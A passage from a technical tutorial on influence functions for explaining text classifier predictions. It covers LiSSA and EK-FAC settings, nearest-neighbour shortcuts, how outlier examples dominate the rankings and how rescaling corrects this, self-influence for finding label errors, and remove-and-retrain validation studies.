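The scale *c* has to be larger than the largest curvature, or the loop may diverge. But a large scale slows convergence, because each repetition removes only a small fraction of the error in the flat directions. In the flattest directions that fraction is λ/*c*, so the depth should be several times *c*/λ.

Damping must also outweigh any negative curvature in the Hessian, because the error grows with each iteration in any direction where the curvature stays negative. Many researchers avoid this problem by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature. It keeps the curvature of the softmax loss but treats the logits as a linear function of the weights.

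Han and colleagues fine-tuned only the last 4 of BERT's 12 layers and the output layer on 10,000 examples. They used a damping of 0.003, a scale of 10,000, a depth of 2,500 and batches of 8. They ran the loop once per query and checked each time that it had converged. For each query, the loop processes 20,000 examples (2,500 batches of 8), and step 7 then needs another 10,000 gradients. On an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018, this work takes the ten minutes per query mentioned earlier.

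Whether these numbers work depends on where the code puts the damping. With step 4 as written, a damping of 0.003 and a scale of 10,000 would remove only three ten-millionths of the error in a flat direction per repetition, so 2,500 repetitions would remove almost none of it. The settings make sense for a common variant that leaves the damping outside the division, so that *s* becomes *v* + (1 − λ)*s* − *h*/*c*. Each repetition then removes at least 0.3% of the error, and less than 0.1% is left after 2,500. But this variant adds a damping of λ*c* to the Hessian, which is 30 rather than 0.003.

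The inverse Hessian divides each direction of the gradient by its curvature plus the damping. With damping as large as 30, the score is nearly the same as gradient similarity divided by 30 wherever the curvature is far below 30, and only the directions with the highest curvature are scaled differently. That difference can still matter, as *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) found with ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each. Unrelated sentences generally looked more alike under gradient similarity than under influence, so it was easier to match a sentence with its own paraphrase using influence. Klochkov and Liu suggest that the high-curvature directions carry features common to most text, such as sentence structure, and that the inverse Hessian gives them less weight, much as a search engine gives less weight to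 common words.

Klochkov and Liu also replace trial and error with rules based on two measurements of the Gauss-Newton Hessian, its largest eigenvalue (the steepest curvature) and its trace (the sum of the curvatures in all directions). The scale should be the largest eigenvalue plus the damping. The batch size should be at least about twice the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue. The depth should be at least twice the scale divided by the damping, though that minimum still leaves about 14% of the error in the flattest directions. For a ResNet-18 with a largest eigenvalue of about 270 and a damping of 5, they recommend batches of 100 and a depth of 150. For the language model Mistral 7B, the depth rises to 2,000.

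Studies disagree about how small batches can be. Guo and colleagues found that one example per batch is enough for BERT with 1,000 to 2,000 iterations, averaged over up to four independent runs. Klochkov and Liu show that batches that are too small can prevent convergence. In their ResNet-18 test, averaging ten runs with batches of 10 converged more slowly than one run with batches of 100, although both used the same amount of data. Both findings may be right, because the minimum batch size depends on how concentrated the model's curvature is, but a new model needs its own test.

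The simplest convergence check is to watch whether *s* stops changing. Watching the scores is better, because small changes in *s* may or may not affect the ranking. Klochkov and Liu do this by correlating the scores at successive repetitions. Another direct test is to multiply the final *s* by the damped Hessian on a large fresh batch and check that the result is close to *v*. Running the loop again with a different random seed and comparing the top twenty examples is also worth the small amount of extra compute.

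These checks matter because LiSSA has a reputation for instability, which *HyperINF* (2024) also mentions. In *DataInf*, Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that LiSSA's scores on one paraphrase dataset correlated at 0.45 with an exact calculation, compared with 0.50 for gradient similarity. But they ran only ten repetitions of LiSSA, so this is better evidence against stopping early than against the method.

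### Searching only the nearest neighbours

With all 392,702 MNLI training pairs, step 7 becomes the bottleneck. Guo and colleagues report that each query takes more than two hours in total. Their timings imply that step 7 takes about 0.025 seconds per training example, or 2.7 hours for the full set, while the loop takes around ten minutes.

FastIF computes step 7 only for the training examples whose final encoder vectors are closest to the query's. Together with the small batches, this greatly reduces the time.

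| Version | Minutes per query |
|---|---|
| All training examples, original loop | More than 120 |
| 1,000 neighbours, original loop | 10.9 |
| 1,000 neighbours, faster loop | 3.1 |
| 1,000 neighbours, faster loop, four graphics cards | 1.5 |

The last row is the source of the advertised speed-up of about 80 times. On a single card, it is 38 times.

The neighbours leave out most of the influential examples. Guo and colleagues ranked the whole training set by influence for each of 100 queries and checked how many of the most influential examples were among the query's nearest neighbours. The nearest 5,000 contained about 20% of them, and the nearest 50,000 about 60%. Finding 20% is far better than chance, since 5,000 is little more than 1% of the data, but the fast version searches only the nearest 1,000, so it misses at least about 80%.

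Guo and colleagues also report correlations above 95% between the fast scores and the full ones. This is compatible with the point above because fast scores exist only for the preselected neighbours. The correlations show that the faster loop gives these 1,000 examples nearly the same scores as the slow one, but they don't cover the other 391,702 examples, which include most of the highest-scoring ones.

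The search also misses some kinds of examples more than others. For correct predictions, the neighbours included more of the harmful examples than of the helpful ones, and for errors it was the other way round. Guo and colleagues measure harm against the correct label, so in both cases the search is worse at finding examples that support the prediction than examples that oppose it, and the supporting examples are the ones someone debugging an error wants most.

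Preselection therefore suits tasks that need some influential examples quickly, such as choosing data for further fine-tuning. It is a risky basis for claims about what the top examples have in common, because every candidate already resembles the query in the encoder's final layer.

When there are many queries, sharing one pass through the training data saves time without this loss. Steps 1 to 6 run separately for each query, and then a single pass multiplies each training gradient by all the stored lists. At Guo and colleagues' speeds, fifty MNLI queries would take about 140 hours one at a time, but about five hours with a shared pass. The fifty lists need roughly 3 gigabytes of memory.

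### Using fewer weights

Both Han and colleagues and Guo and colleagues froze layers, which saves time at every step. The scores still cover every weight trained on the labelled data, because the frozen layers didn't change during fine-tuning. However, the classifier they explain differs slightly from the one that full fine-tuning would have produced.

You can also fine-tune all the layers and compute scores for only some of them. The output layer takes the least compute. For two labels, it has only about 1,500 weights on top of BERT's sentence vector, so you can build and invert its Hessian exactly in about a second. The Hessian needs a little damping because adding the same amount to both logits doesn't change the predicted probabilities. If the encoder was frozen throughout fine-tuning, this calculation covers every trained weight, so there's no reason to use anything else.

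If the encoder also learned from the labelled data, the output layer is a poor substitute for the whole model. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* compares layers by using each layer's influence scores to remove 30% of a training set that contains wrong labels, then retraining. For Mistral 7B, the best layers gave 10–15% higher accuracy than the worst, and the classification layer was usually the worst. The first two groups of attention layers generally did best. Yeh and colleagues, who prefer the first layer, note that their criticism of the last layer may not hold when only that layer is fine-tuned.

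### Approximating the Hessian once

LiSSA has to run again for every query. An alternative is to build an easily inverted approximation of the Hessian once and reuse it across queries. The usual choice in 2026 is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

The method first ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the Hessian per layer. A 768-by-768 layer has 589,824 weights, so its block alone would have about 350 billion entries. But at each word position, the layer's gradient is the outer product of two lists of 768 numbers, the activations entering the layer and the loss gradients at its output. K-FAC, an older method by Martens and Grosse, treats the two as statistically independent, so the block factors into two 768-by-768 matrices, one for the activations and one for the output gradients. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains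 that these matrices can be inverted separately and that, for the usual classification loss, K-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton Hessian.

The independence assumption gives inaccurate curvatures. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but uses the data to measure the curvature along each one, as described in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026). That study estimates these curvatures from its full fine-tuning set. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses 5,000 training examples for the two matrices, adds a damping of 0.001, and saves the result to disk for reuse. It also reports that attention layers performed about as well as the larger feed-forward layers and needed much less memory.

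A damping value is hard to interpret without knowing which model it was used with. Kwon and colleagues set it separately for each layer, at a tenth of the average squared gradient per weight, so it adjusts automatically to the size of the gradients.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses EK-FAC to even out the steep and flat directions before running a loop like LiSSA's. This combination takes fewer repetitions than the plain loop and gives more accurate results than EK-FAC alone.

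### DataInf for LoRA

Many engineers now fine-tune large models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices for each chosen layer. For a 768-by-768 layer, two rank-4 matrices have 6,144 weights in total, about 1% as many as the layer itself.

Kwon and colleagues designed DataInf for this case. They replace each layer's Hessian with the average, over the training examples, of the gradient multiplied by its own transpose. Inverting this average is slow, but a standard formula quickly inverts the damped matrix for a single example, so DataInf inverts each example's matrix and then averages the inverses. This gives a different result from inverting the average. For example, the average of 1 and 3 is 2, whose inverse is 0.5, while the average of their inverses is 0.67. Kwon and colleagues prove that the possible error grows with the square of the number of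 weights in a layer, so the method suits LoRA, which trains few weights per layer.

The DataInf experiments used RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, with 20% of the training labels flipped. DataInf scored 4,500 training examples from a set of paired questions in 13 seconds, compared with 70 seconds for LiSSA and 11,279 seconds (just over three hours) for the exact inverse. On the paraphrase dataset where LiSSA's correlation with the exact scores was 0.45, DataInf's was 0.64 at rank 1 and generally fell at higher ranks. DataInf is accurate enough to find many wrong labels, and did so about as well as the exact calculation, but the precise order of its top ten examples isn't reliable.

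### Tools and choices in 2026

Few people need to write these methods themselves. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dattri library includes LiSSA, EK-FAC and DataInf and suits comparisons on smaller models, and that Kronfluence provides EK-FAC for models of up to about 8 billion weights. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses Kronfluence with a normalised version of the score. *dattri-LLM* (2026) introduces a library for larger language models, and *Traceprop* (2026) introduces a tool that traces predictions in a single pass.

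Quirke and colleagues' library Bergson can save training gradients to disk, so that new queries don't require another pass through the training data. For Guo and colleagues' BERT, the gradients would take up about 59 megabytes per example, or 23 terabytes for MNLI, unless the library compresses them. LoRA gradients are far smaller. Bergson also includes MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run instead of relying on the final weights. In Quirke and colleagues' GPT-2 test, MAGIC followed the results of retraining much more closely than EK-FAC did, but it requires control over the training run and takes much more computing time.

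| Model and data | Method | Cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder of any size, trained output layer | Exact inverse for the output layer | About a second, plus one pass through the data | Doesn't suit encoders that were fine-tuned |
| BERT, 10,000 examples, a few queries | LiSSA over the unfrozen layers | About 10 minutes per query on an older card | Needs a convergence check |
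| BERT, 400,000 examples, a few quick queries | LiSSA with 1,000 neighbours | 1.5 to 3 minutes per query | Misses at least 80% of the top examples |
| BERT, 400,000 examples, dozens of queries | LiSSA or EK-FAC with a shared pass | About 5 hours for 50 queries with LiSSA | Long wait for the first result |
| LoRA adapter of low rank, a few thousand examples | DataInf | Under a minute | Approximate order |
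| Fully fine-tuned model with 1 to 8 billion weights | EK-FAC on selected layers | One-off preparation, then a pass through the data | Ignores interactions between layers |
| Any model whose training run can be repeated, large budget | MAGIC | More than the training run itself | Needs control of the training run |

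## Why a few training examples dominate the rankings

Influence scores often rank the same few training examples highest, whichever method computes them. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) trained a network on 20,000 surnames from 18 languages to predict a name's language. It correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The six training names that most supported this prediction, including Tokovoi, Bakai and Jugai, look little like "Vasyukov". All six are Russian surnames that the network misclassified as Japanese. The training data also contained similar names, such as Gasyukov, Tsayukov and Haryukov, but none of these three ranked in the top six.

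The six names ranked highly because the network got them wrong. Their large residuals gave them large gradients, and so large scores for almost every query. A wrong label is one cause of a large residual. Ambiguous or unusual texts, such as a sarcastic rave, can also keep large residuals because the rest of the training data trains the model toward a different label. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) lists domination by such outliers as a known problem with gradient similarity.

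Approximation error is not the only reason a few examples dominate the rankings. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) measured influence directly, by training a finished model further with and without a given example. In almost all cases, the same two training examples had the most influence, whatever the query. The experiment used tabular data and tested only a subset of the training set, but it suggests that some examples really affect predictions across queries.

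### Two invented reviews

In this example, the classifier classifies the suspense drama as positive with a probability of 0.82, and its training set contains a correctly labelled rave and a complaint mislabelled as positive. To simplify the arithmetic, the scores use only the last layer and leave out the Hessian, and the encoder's vectors all have length 1.

| | "A handsome, gripping period thriller" | "I want my two hours back" |
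|---|---|---|
| Label in the training data | Positive | Positive (wrong) |
| Model's probability for that label | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Residual for that label | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Similarity to the query | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Raw score | 0.016 | 0.068 |
| Score after dividing by both gradient lengths | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Score after subtracting the average over other queries | 0.013 | 0.007 |

The complaint's raw score is four times the thriller's, although the complaint is much less similar to the query. Its residual is 19 times as large, so the thriller can outrank it only for queries that are more than 19 times as similar to the thriller as to the complaint. For most other positive predictions, the complaint would also outrank the thriller. For negative predictions, the sign of the complaint's score flips, so it would rank high among the opposing examples instead.

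### Rescaling the scores

Barshan and colleagues fix this by limiting how much the whole model may change. If reweighting an example may move the weights by only a fixed distance, an example with a huge gradient uses up that distance after a tiny change in its weight. The best example is then the one that changes the query's loss most per unit of movement:

θ-RelatIF = score / ‖H⁻¹ ∇L(z)‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector. A second version limits the expected squared change in the model's losses instead of the movement of its weights:

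ℓ-RelatIF = score / √(∇L(z) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z))

Without the Hessian, both versions divide the score by the length of the training example's gradient. Dividing by the length of the query's gradient as well gives the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

cosine = ∇L(q) · ∇L(z) / (‖∇L(q)‖ ‖∇L(z)‖)

The extra division doesn't change the ranking, because the query's gradient is the same for every training example. Sindlinger and colleagues normalise their Hessian-based scores in a similar way to stop outliers from dominating.

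In the invented example, normalising puts the thriller first, with a score equal to its similarity to the query. With two labels, only the last layer and no Hessian, normalising always cancels the residuals except for their signs, so the method amounts to a nearest-neighbour search that takes labels into account. With the Hessian or more layers, the method differs from nearest-neighbour search. Barshan and colleagues found that RelatIF's top examples overlapped with the nearest neighbours by 26–35% for a logistic regression on handwritten digits, and by only 2.6–5.6% for a small image network.

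For "Vasyukov", RelatIF replaced the misclassified names with six that end in "kov". On the digits, Barshan and colleagues found the top supporting example for each of 10,000 test images. Ordinary influence selected only 2,704 different training images, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.17. θ-RelatIF selected 8,582, with an average probability of 0.93.

However, a normalised score no longer estimates what happens when you remove an example. Barshan and colleagues removed the top example for each of 100 digits and retrained the model. Removing the example ranked highest by ordinary influence raised the query's loss by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0084 for θ-RelatIF, a difference within the margin of error. But removing the ordinary influence example changed the training losses eleven times as much. RelatIF therefore suits someone who wants to understand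 one prediction. Barshan and colleagues suggest that someone cleaning the data may want to see both lists.

RelatIF also needs more compute, because it requires H⁻¹∇L(z) for every training example. At Han and colleagues' speeds, LiSSA would take more than a month for 10,000 examples, so EK-FAC is a better choice here.

Cosine similarity needs much less computation but has its own bias. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, put the same questions into different answer formats, such as true/false and multiple choice. After correcting for noise, they found cosines near 0.4 between different tasks in the same format, and near zero between different formats of the same task. An ordinary classifier has only one answer format, so this bias matters mainly when a generative model does the classifying and its training data mixes formats.

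Another option is to change the loss used for the training example. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, replace −log *p* with the negative log-odds, −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct answer. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient divided by 1 − *p*, which removes the residual for that answer. They tested this on a generative model that had learned invented facts from its fine-tuning documents. In one setting, the change raised the share of relevant documents that gradient similarity recovered from 1% to 35%. The share reached 100% when they also counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. As with the cosine, the drawback is that an example the model already fits perfectly can rank first even if removing it would change nothing.

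The last remedy subtracts the example's average influence on other queries:

centred score = score(q, z) − average of score(q′, z) over other queries q′

*TICDA* (2026), which traces predictions on tabular data, uses the same average to summarise how an example affects a set of queries. The last row of the table assumes that the other queries have the same predicted label and confidence as the suspense drama, and that their average similarity is 0.20 to the thriller and 0.18 to the complaint. The complaint loses most of its score because it affects the suspense drama barely more than it affects the other queries on average.

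The comparison queries need the same predicted label as the query. If half of them were negative predictions, the complaint's positive and negative scores would roughly cancel, leaving little to subtract. Centring also hides real causes, since an example that supports every positive prediction supports this one too. The example's residual still multiplies the centred score, but dividing by the standard deviation of the example's scores across queries removes this factor.

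### Self-influence and label errors

The number under the square root in ℓ-RelatIF is the example's *self-influence*, the score it gets when it serves as its own query:

self-influence = ∇L(z) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Self-influence estimates how much the model's loss on an example would rise if that example were removed from the training set. *TICDA* shows that in a linear model with squared loss, self-influence equals the leverage times the squared residual, up to a constant factor that depends on how the loss is scaled. Squaring greatly increases the contrast between examples. Without the Hessian, the complaint's self-influence in the two-review example is 361 times the thriller's.

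Self-influence is useful for finding wrong labels. It requires no query, so you can sort the whole training set by it and read from the top. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes a counterpart based on retraining, the memorisation score, which measures how much more likely the model is to produce an example's label when it is trained on that example. Mislabelled examples tend to score high because the rest of the data would not lead the model to predict their labels.

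*TAKE* (Vo, Nguyen and Gupta, 2026) calls the pattern "hard-sample bias" and proves a condition under which it must occur. Noisy examples have higher self-influence than clean ones, on average, if their gradients are longer by a factor greater than the square root of the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. That threshold is about 7.4 for Klochkov and Liu's ResNet-18. By comparison, the complaint's gradient is 19 times as long as the thriller's.

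An example can have high self-influence even when its label is correct. In the four-review model from earlier, review D ("not good") has a correct label that the model can't fit, and its self-influence is more than six times that of review A. When *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* ranked handwritten digits by self-influence, many of the top images were ambiguous or badly distorted. Someone has to read the examples before changing any labels.

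The method can also miss a wrong label if fine-tuning runs long enough for the model to memorise it, because the residual then shrinks towards zero and so does the self-influence. Vo and colleagues combine gradient lengths from throughout training rather than relying on the final model alone. They do this to select clean, informative examples, but the same record would help find memorised errors, whose gradients should stay large until late in training.

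*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores training examples by how much more uncertain the model is about a query without them, instead of by the change in loss. This credits examples that settle an uncertain prediction rather than examples with noisy labels.

### Cancellation in the last layer

The choice of layer can make the dominance worse. Yeh and colleagues trace this to weights that almost every training example uses, such as a bias, a number the model adds to its output whatever the input. Some examples raise the bias and others lower it, so these changes may nearly cancel out during training. Yet each change still counts towards the influence scores of the example that caused it.

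Yeh and colleagues measure this *cancellation effect* by adding up the lengths of all the gradients for a set of weights, each multiplied by the learning rate, and dividing the sum by how far those weights actually moved. Their news classifier, a small convolutional network, had only 102 biases. The total gradient for the biases was slightly larger than for the other weights, but the biases moved only about a sixth as far. Leaving the biases out of the scores nearly doubled the effect of removing supporting examples and quadrupled the effect of removing opposing ones.

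The last layer has a similar problem because its representations of different texts are so alike that the residual largely decides the ranking. In a toxicity classifier fine-tuned from BERT, one training comment was among the 20 strongest supporting or opposing examples for 39 of 40 random queries. On average, the top 100 examples by last-layer score shared 49 examples with the top 100 by residuals alone, but only 22 with the top 100 by similarity alone.

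Yeh and colleagues' alternative, TracIn-WE, compares gradients for the word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words at the network's input. A sentence produces a gradient only for the words it contains, so the score is a sum over the words that the two texts share:

TracIn-WE = sum over shared words *w* of ∇L(q) · ∇L(z), with both gradients taken for the embedding of *w*

A complaint that shares no important words with the query can no longer score highly just because its residual is large. The gradients still depend on context because they pass through all the later layers. The sum also shows which words matter. For example, one non-toxic training comment opposed two toxic predictions, mainly through "lazy" in one case and "end" in the other. Texts with no words in common can still influence each other through the markers that BERT adds at the start and end of every input.

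To test the scores, Yeh and colleagues removed the top supporting or opposing examples, retrained the model ten times for each setting, and recorded how its output for the correct label changed. They used 40 queries for toxicity, 100 for AG News (news articles on four topics) and 30 for MNLI. They removed 10 to 100 examples at a time for toxicity and AG News, and 20 to 5,000 for MNLI. Each cell gives the average change from removing supporting examples, followed by the average change from removing opposing ones. If the scores are good, the first number should be large and negative, and the second large and positive.

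| Data and model | TracIn, last layer | TracIn, word embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, BERT | −0.013 / +0.023 | −0.100 / +0.149 |
| AG News, BERT | −0.021 / +0.028 | −0.166 / +0.130 |
| MNLI, BERT | +0.006 / +0.026 | −0.198 / +0.169 |
| Toxicity, RoBERTa | +0.001 / +0.003 | −0.030 / +0.033 |

For MNLI, the word-embedding version uses only the ten words with the largest gradients in each text. For toxicity and AG News, removing ten examples chosen using word embeddings had a larger effect than removing 100 chosen using the last layer. The advantage is smaller for RoBERTa, where a last-layer influence function gave −0.011 and +0.023. Simple word matching explains part of the gain. A score that combined the residuals with a standard measure of word overlap also beat the last-layer method on toxicity and AG News, but not on MNLI.

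Cancellation may not explain these results. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* calculated the cancellation ratio for models fine-tuned on eight GLUE tasks with some wrong labels. The correlation between this ratio and accuracy after removing the lowest-scoring examples never exceeded 0.4 in absolute value. That test involves cleaning a whole dataset rather than explaining one query, so each paper could be right about its own task.

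The same study also replaced average scores with votes. Each correctly classified validation example gives *k* votes to the training example with the lowest score, *k* − 1 to the next, and so on, so a very large score counts no more than any other first place. With votes, TracIn on Mistral 7B's classification layer rose from 12th to joint first among the combinations of method and layer. The last layer may therefore contain useful information that averaging hides when a few scores are very large.

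### How concentrated influence is

Guo and colleagues examined 400 wrong predictions by BERT on MNLI and HANS. They found that a few training examples pushed the model strongly towards the correct label, while many pushed it weakly towards the wrong one.

| Queries | Share of training examples that oppose the error | Average strength, opposing / supporting |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 5% | 8.66 / 0.34 |
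| MNLI | 27% | 136.89 / 44.19 |

Influence strengths are comparable only within a row of the table. On the HANS pairs, the 5% of examples that opposed the error accounted for more than half of total influence. Errors like these have no single cause that could be deleted from the training data, but giving more weight to a few strong opposing examples might correct them. However, Guo and colleagues scored only each query's 1,000 nearest neighbours, so they may have missed some strong supporting examples.

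They also found examples tend to have similar effects on different groups of queries. Average influence on the three types of HANS pair correlated at 0.99, and its correlation with influence on MNLI errors ranged from 0.67 to 0.92. These figures cover only training examples that appeared among the neighbours in both groups. BERT's mistakes on HANS also mostly come from wrongly answering "entailment", so a training pair with a large residual pushes most of them the same way.

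More recent results are similar. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, the mislabelled examples for Llama-3.2 1B clustered at both ends of the influence ranking, so many were ranked among the most helpful. Removing low-scoring examples worked no better than removing random ones. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) ranked the fine-tuning examples that made language models misbehave, first using 44 test questions and then 22. The relationship between an example's rank and the misbehaviour it caused hardly changed.

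None of these studies counts the distinct top-ranked examples across thousands of queries for a fine-tuned text classifier, as Barshan and colleagues did for images. Any run with many queries could easily report the ratio of different examples ranked first to the number of queries. In Barshan and colleagues' digit experiment, this ratio is 0.27 for ordinary influence and 0.86 for θ-RelatIF.

### Checking one example

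You can check whether a training example is specific to one query or dominates the rankings for every query by running the LiSSA loop once more with that example as the query. This works because the Hessian is symmetric, so two texts get the same score whichever one is the query.

1. Run the loop with the training example in place of the query, which gives H⁻¹∇L(z).
2. Multiply the result by the gradient of the original query, and by the gradients of about 200 other texts with the same predicted label.
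3. Divide each score by the length of that text's gradient, because uncertain predictions get larger scores from every training example.
4. See where the original query falls among the 200.

If the query falls near the middle, the example is globally dominant. If it falls in the top few percent, the example has a specific connection to the query, even if its residual is also large. In the invented case, the complaint affects the suspense drama only 1.1 times as much as it affects an average text, but it affects the thriller 4.5 times as much.

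If a dominant example has a large residual, its label is worth checking. If the residual is small, the text is worth reading closely, because it may contain a feature that the model relies on for many different texts.

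## Checking the scores by removing examples and retraining

An influence score estimates how a classifier's prediction would change if a training example were removed and the classifier retrained. Researchers can check this directly with a *remove-and-retrain test*, in which they delete the top-ranked training examples, retrain the classifier, and measure how much the prediction changes. They usually delete examples in groups because removing a single example rarely changes a prediction by more than the ordinary variation between training runs.

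### Running the test

The version below uses the groups and the number of seeds that Han and colleagues chose for BERT, with some extra controls:

1. Choose about fifty queries before looking at any scores, and include some errors.
2. For each query, form four groups of equal size: the strongest supporting examples, the strongest opposing examples, examples with scores near zero, and random examples.
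3. Add a second random group with the same mix of labels as the supporting group.
4. Delete one group at a time and fine-tune again from the pretrained encoder with the same settings. Use the same five random seeds for every group and for the full training set.
5. Record the margin of the label that the original model chose, even if the retrained model prefers another one.
6. Subtract the full-data result for the same seed, average over the seeds, and compare each group with the random ones.

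The ordinary random group shows the effect of shrinking the training set. The label-matched group is needed because, with two labels, most supporting examples share the predicted label, so removing them also changes the label balance. Deleting 1,000 positive reviews from a balanced set of 10,000 leaves 4,000 positive and 5,000 negative ones. If the model adjusted fully to the new proportions, the suspense drama's positive probability would fall from 0.82 to about 0.78, even if the deleted reviews had nothing to do with it.

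The margin works better than the probability because it has no upper limit. A probability of 0.99 can rise by at most 0.01, however many opposing examples you delete.

In a similar test, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* checks whether the behaviour shifts in the expected direction and shifts more than it does after the same change to matched random examples. The study tracks both throughout fine-tuning, because an effect can appear at one stage of training and disappear at the next.

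The test is slow because most of the groups differ from query to query. With three such groups per query, fifty queries and five seeds, it takes 750 training runs, or about 63 hours at five minutes each. The random groups add few runs because many queries can share them.

### What deletion did to BERT's predictions

Han and colleagues deleted 1,000 of the 10,000 training examples at a time for 50 sentiment queries and 30 HANS pairs. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the model's confidence in its original prediction.

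| Deleted 10% | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest supporting | −6.00 ± 1.12 | −11.62 ± 2.09 |
| Strongest opposing | +0.17 ± 0.50 | +2.01 ± 1.44 |
| Scores near zero | −1.30 ± 0.54 | +1.01 ± 0.97 |
| Random | −1.67 ± 0.54 | +0.13 ± 1.07 |

Deleting supporting examples had by far the largest effect on both tasks, and deleting examples with scores near zero had about the same effect as deleting random ones. Deleting opposing examples raised confidence by only about 1.9 points on both tasks compared with random deletion, which is close to the margin of error for the inference task. This effect may be small partly because fine-tuned classifiers are often nearly certain of their answers already, so their confidence has little room to rise.

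This is good evidence that the top 1,000 examples, as a group, support the prediction more than 1,000 random ones do. Without a label-matched group, we can't tell how much of the effect came from a shift in the label proportions. The result also doesn't show that any single example supports the prediction, and someone explaining a prediction usually reads only the top five or ten. After we subtract the effect of random deletion, the sentiment effect is 0.004 percentage points per deleted example, and the group could have passed the test even if half its members had no effect.

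Guo and colleagues removed smaller groups of 1, 5, 25, 50 or 100 MNLI training pairs and measured the loss on the correct label. Removing helpful pairs raised the loss, removing harmful ones lowered it, and both generally had more effect than removing random pairs. The effect grew with group size. The largest group was only 0.025% of the training set, so this test is more demanding than deleting a tenth of the data.

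The fast version of the method changed the loss about as much as the full version, even though it searches only the nearest neighbours and misses most of the highest-scoring examples. This is reassuring for anyone choosing data, but it also shows a weakness of the test, since two quite different lists of examples can do equally well on it.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether influential examples help to predict what the classifier will do. They trained a second model, the simulator, on the same texts but with the classifier's predictions in place of the labels. They then fine-tuned the simulator on influential examples and checked whether it became better at predicting the classifier's output for the query. It improved when the examples supported the classifier's prediction, which means helpful examples when the classifier was right and harmful ones when it was wrong.

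The simulator result is weaker evidence than the retraining result. A training step on a supporting example should raise the probability of the predicted label almost by definition, and the simulator closely resembles the classifier. The test shows that the scores hold for a second model trained on nearly the same data, but not that a person who read the examples could predict the classifier's behaviour.

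### Where the scores failed

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence scores with the effects of leaving out single examples. They began with a network for the Iris flower data that was small enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between scores and actual effects was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and 0.51 when they trained it without. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

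They then tested larger image classifiers. For each one, they took the test image with the highest loss and briefly retrained the finished model without each of that image's 40 most influential training images in turn. The table gives the rank correlations for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10).

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
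|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 weights) | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The scores clearly become less accurate as the networks get deeper. Weight decay helped less consistently, since two of the networks gave more accurate scores without it on the photographs. With one query and 40 training images per cell, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.16, so the smaller differences mean little. Basu and colleagues also found that the correlation depends heavily on the query. On a small network trained on digits, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. It was much lower for training images in the middle of the ranking than for those at the top.

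None of these experiments used text, but Guo and colleagues applied the advice about weight decay to BERT. The reason for the fragility was still unclear, so Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, re-examined both the experiments behind the fragility claim and the metrics used to validate the scores.

Kocijan and Bowman (2020) reported a more worrying failure, this time with text data. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI, an older collection of inference pairs, and scored every training pair by its influence on the loss over MNLI validation data. They then trained new models on subsets of SNLI. If the scores were right, the best-ranked pairs should have produced a better model than random pairs, and the worst-ranked pairs a worse one.

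Training on either the best-ranked or the worst-ranked subsets gave much worse results than training on random subsets of the same size. Pairs from the middle of the ranking did as well as random ones or slightly better, and no subset beat the full training set. Searching for better training settings barely helped. Kocijan and Bowman read through the selected pairs but found no pattern that could explain the poor results. They concluded that the scores carried information, because noise would have given results close to those from random subsets, but they couldn't say what that information was.

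Large residuals may explain this result. They produce extreme scores in both directions, so ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled pairs may fill both ends of the ranking while typical pairs collect in the middle. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* found mislabelled examples at both ends. The size of the change also matters, because an influence score estimates the effect of a tiny change to the full training set, and keeping only the best-ranked quarter of SNLI removes three quarters of it. Han and colleagues removed only a tenth of their data, and Guo and colleagues removed far less. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using the scores to build a small training set, but weaker evidence against using them to explain a prediction.

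### The proximal Bregman response

Li and colleagues' distinctions imply that a method can fail a retraining test simply because it estimates a different kind of influence. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that this happens in neural networks. They trace most of the mismatch with retraining to the three causes mentioned earlier, which they call gaps.

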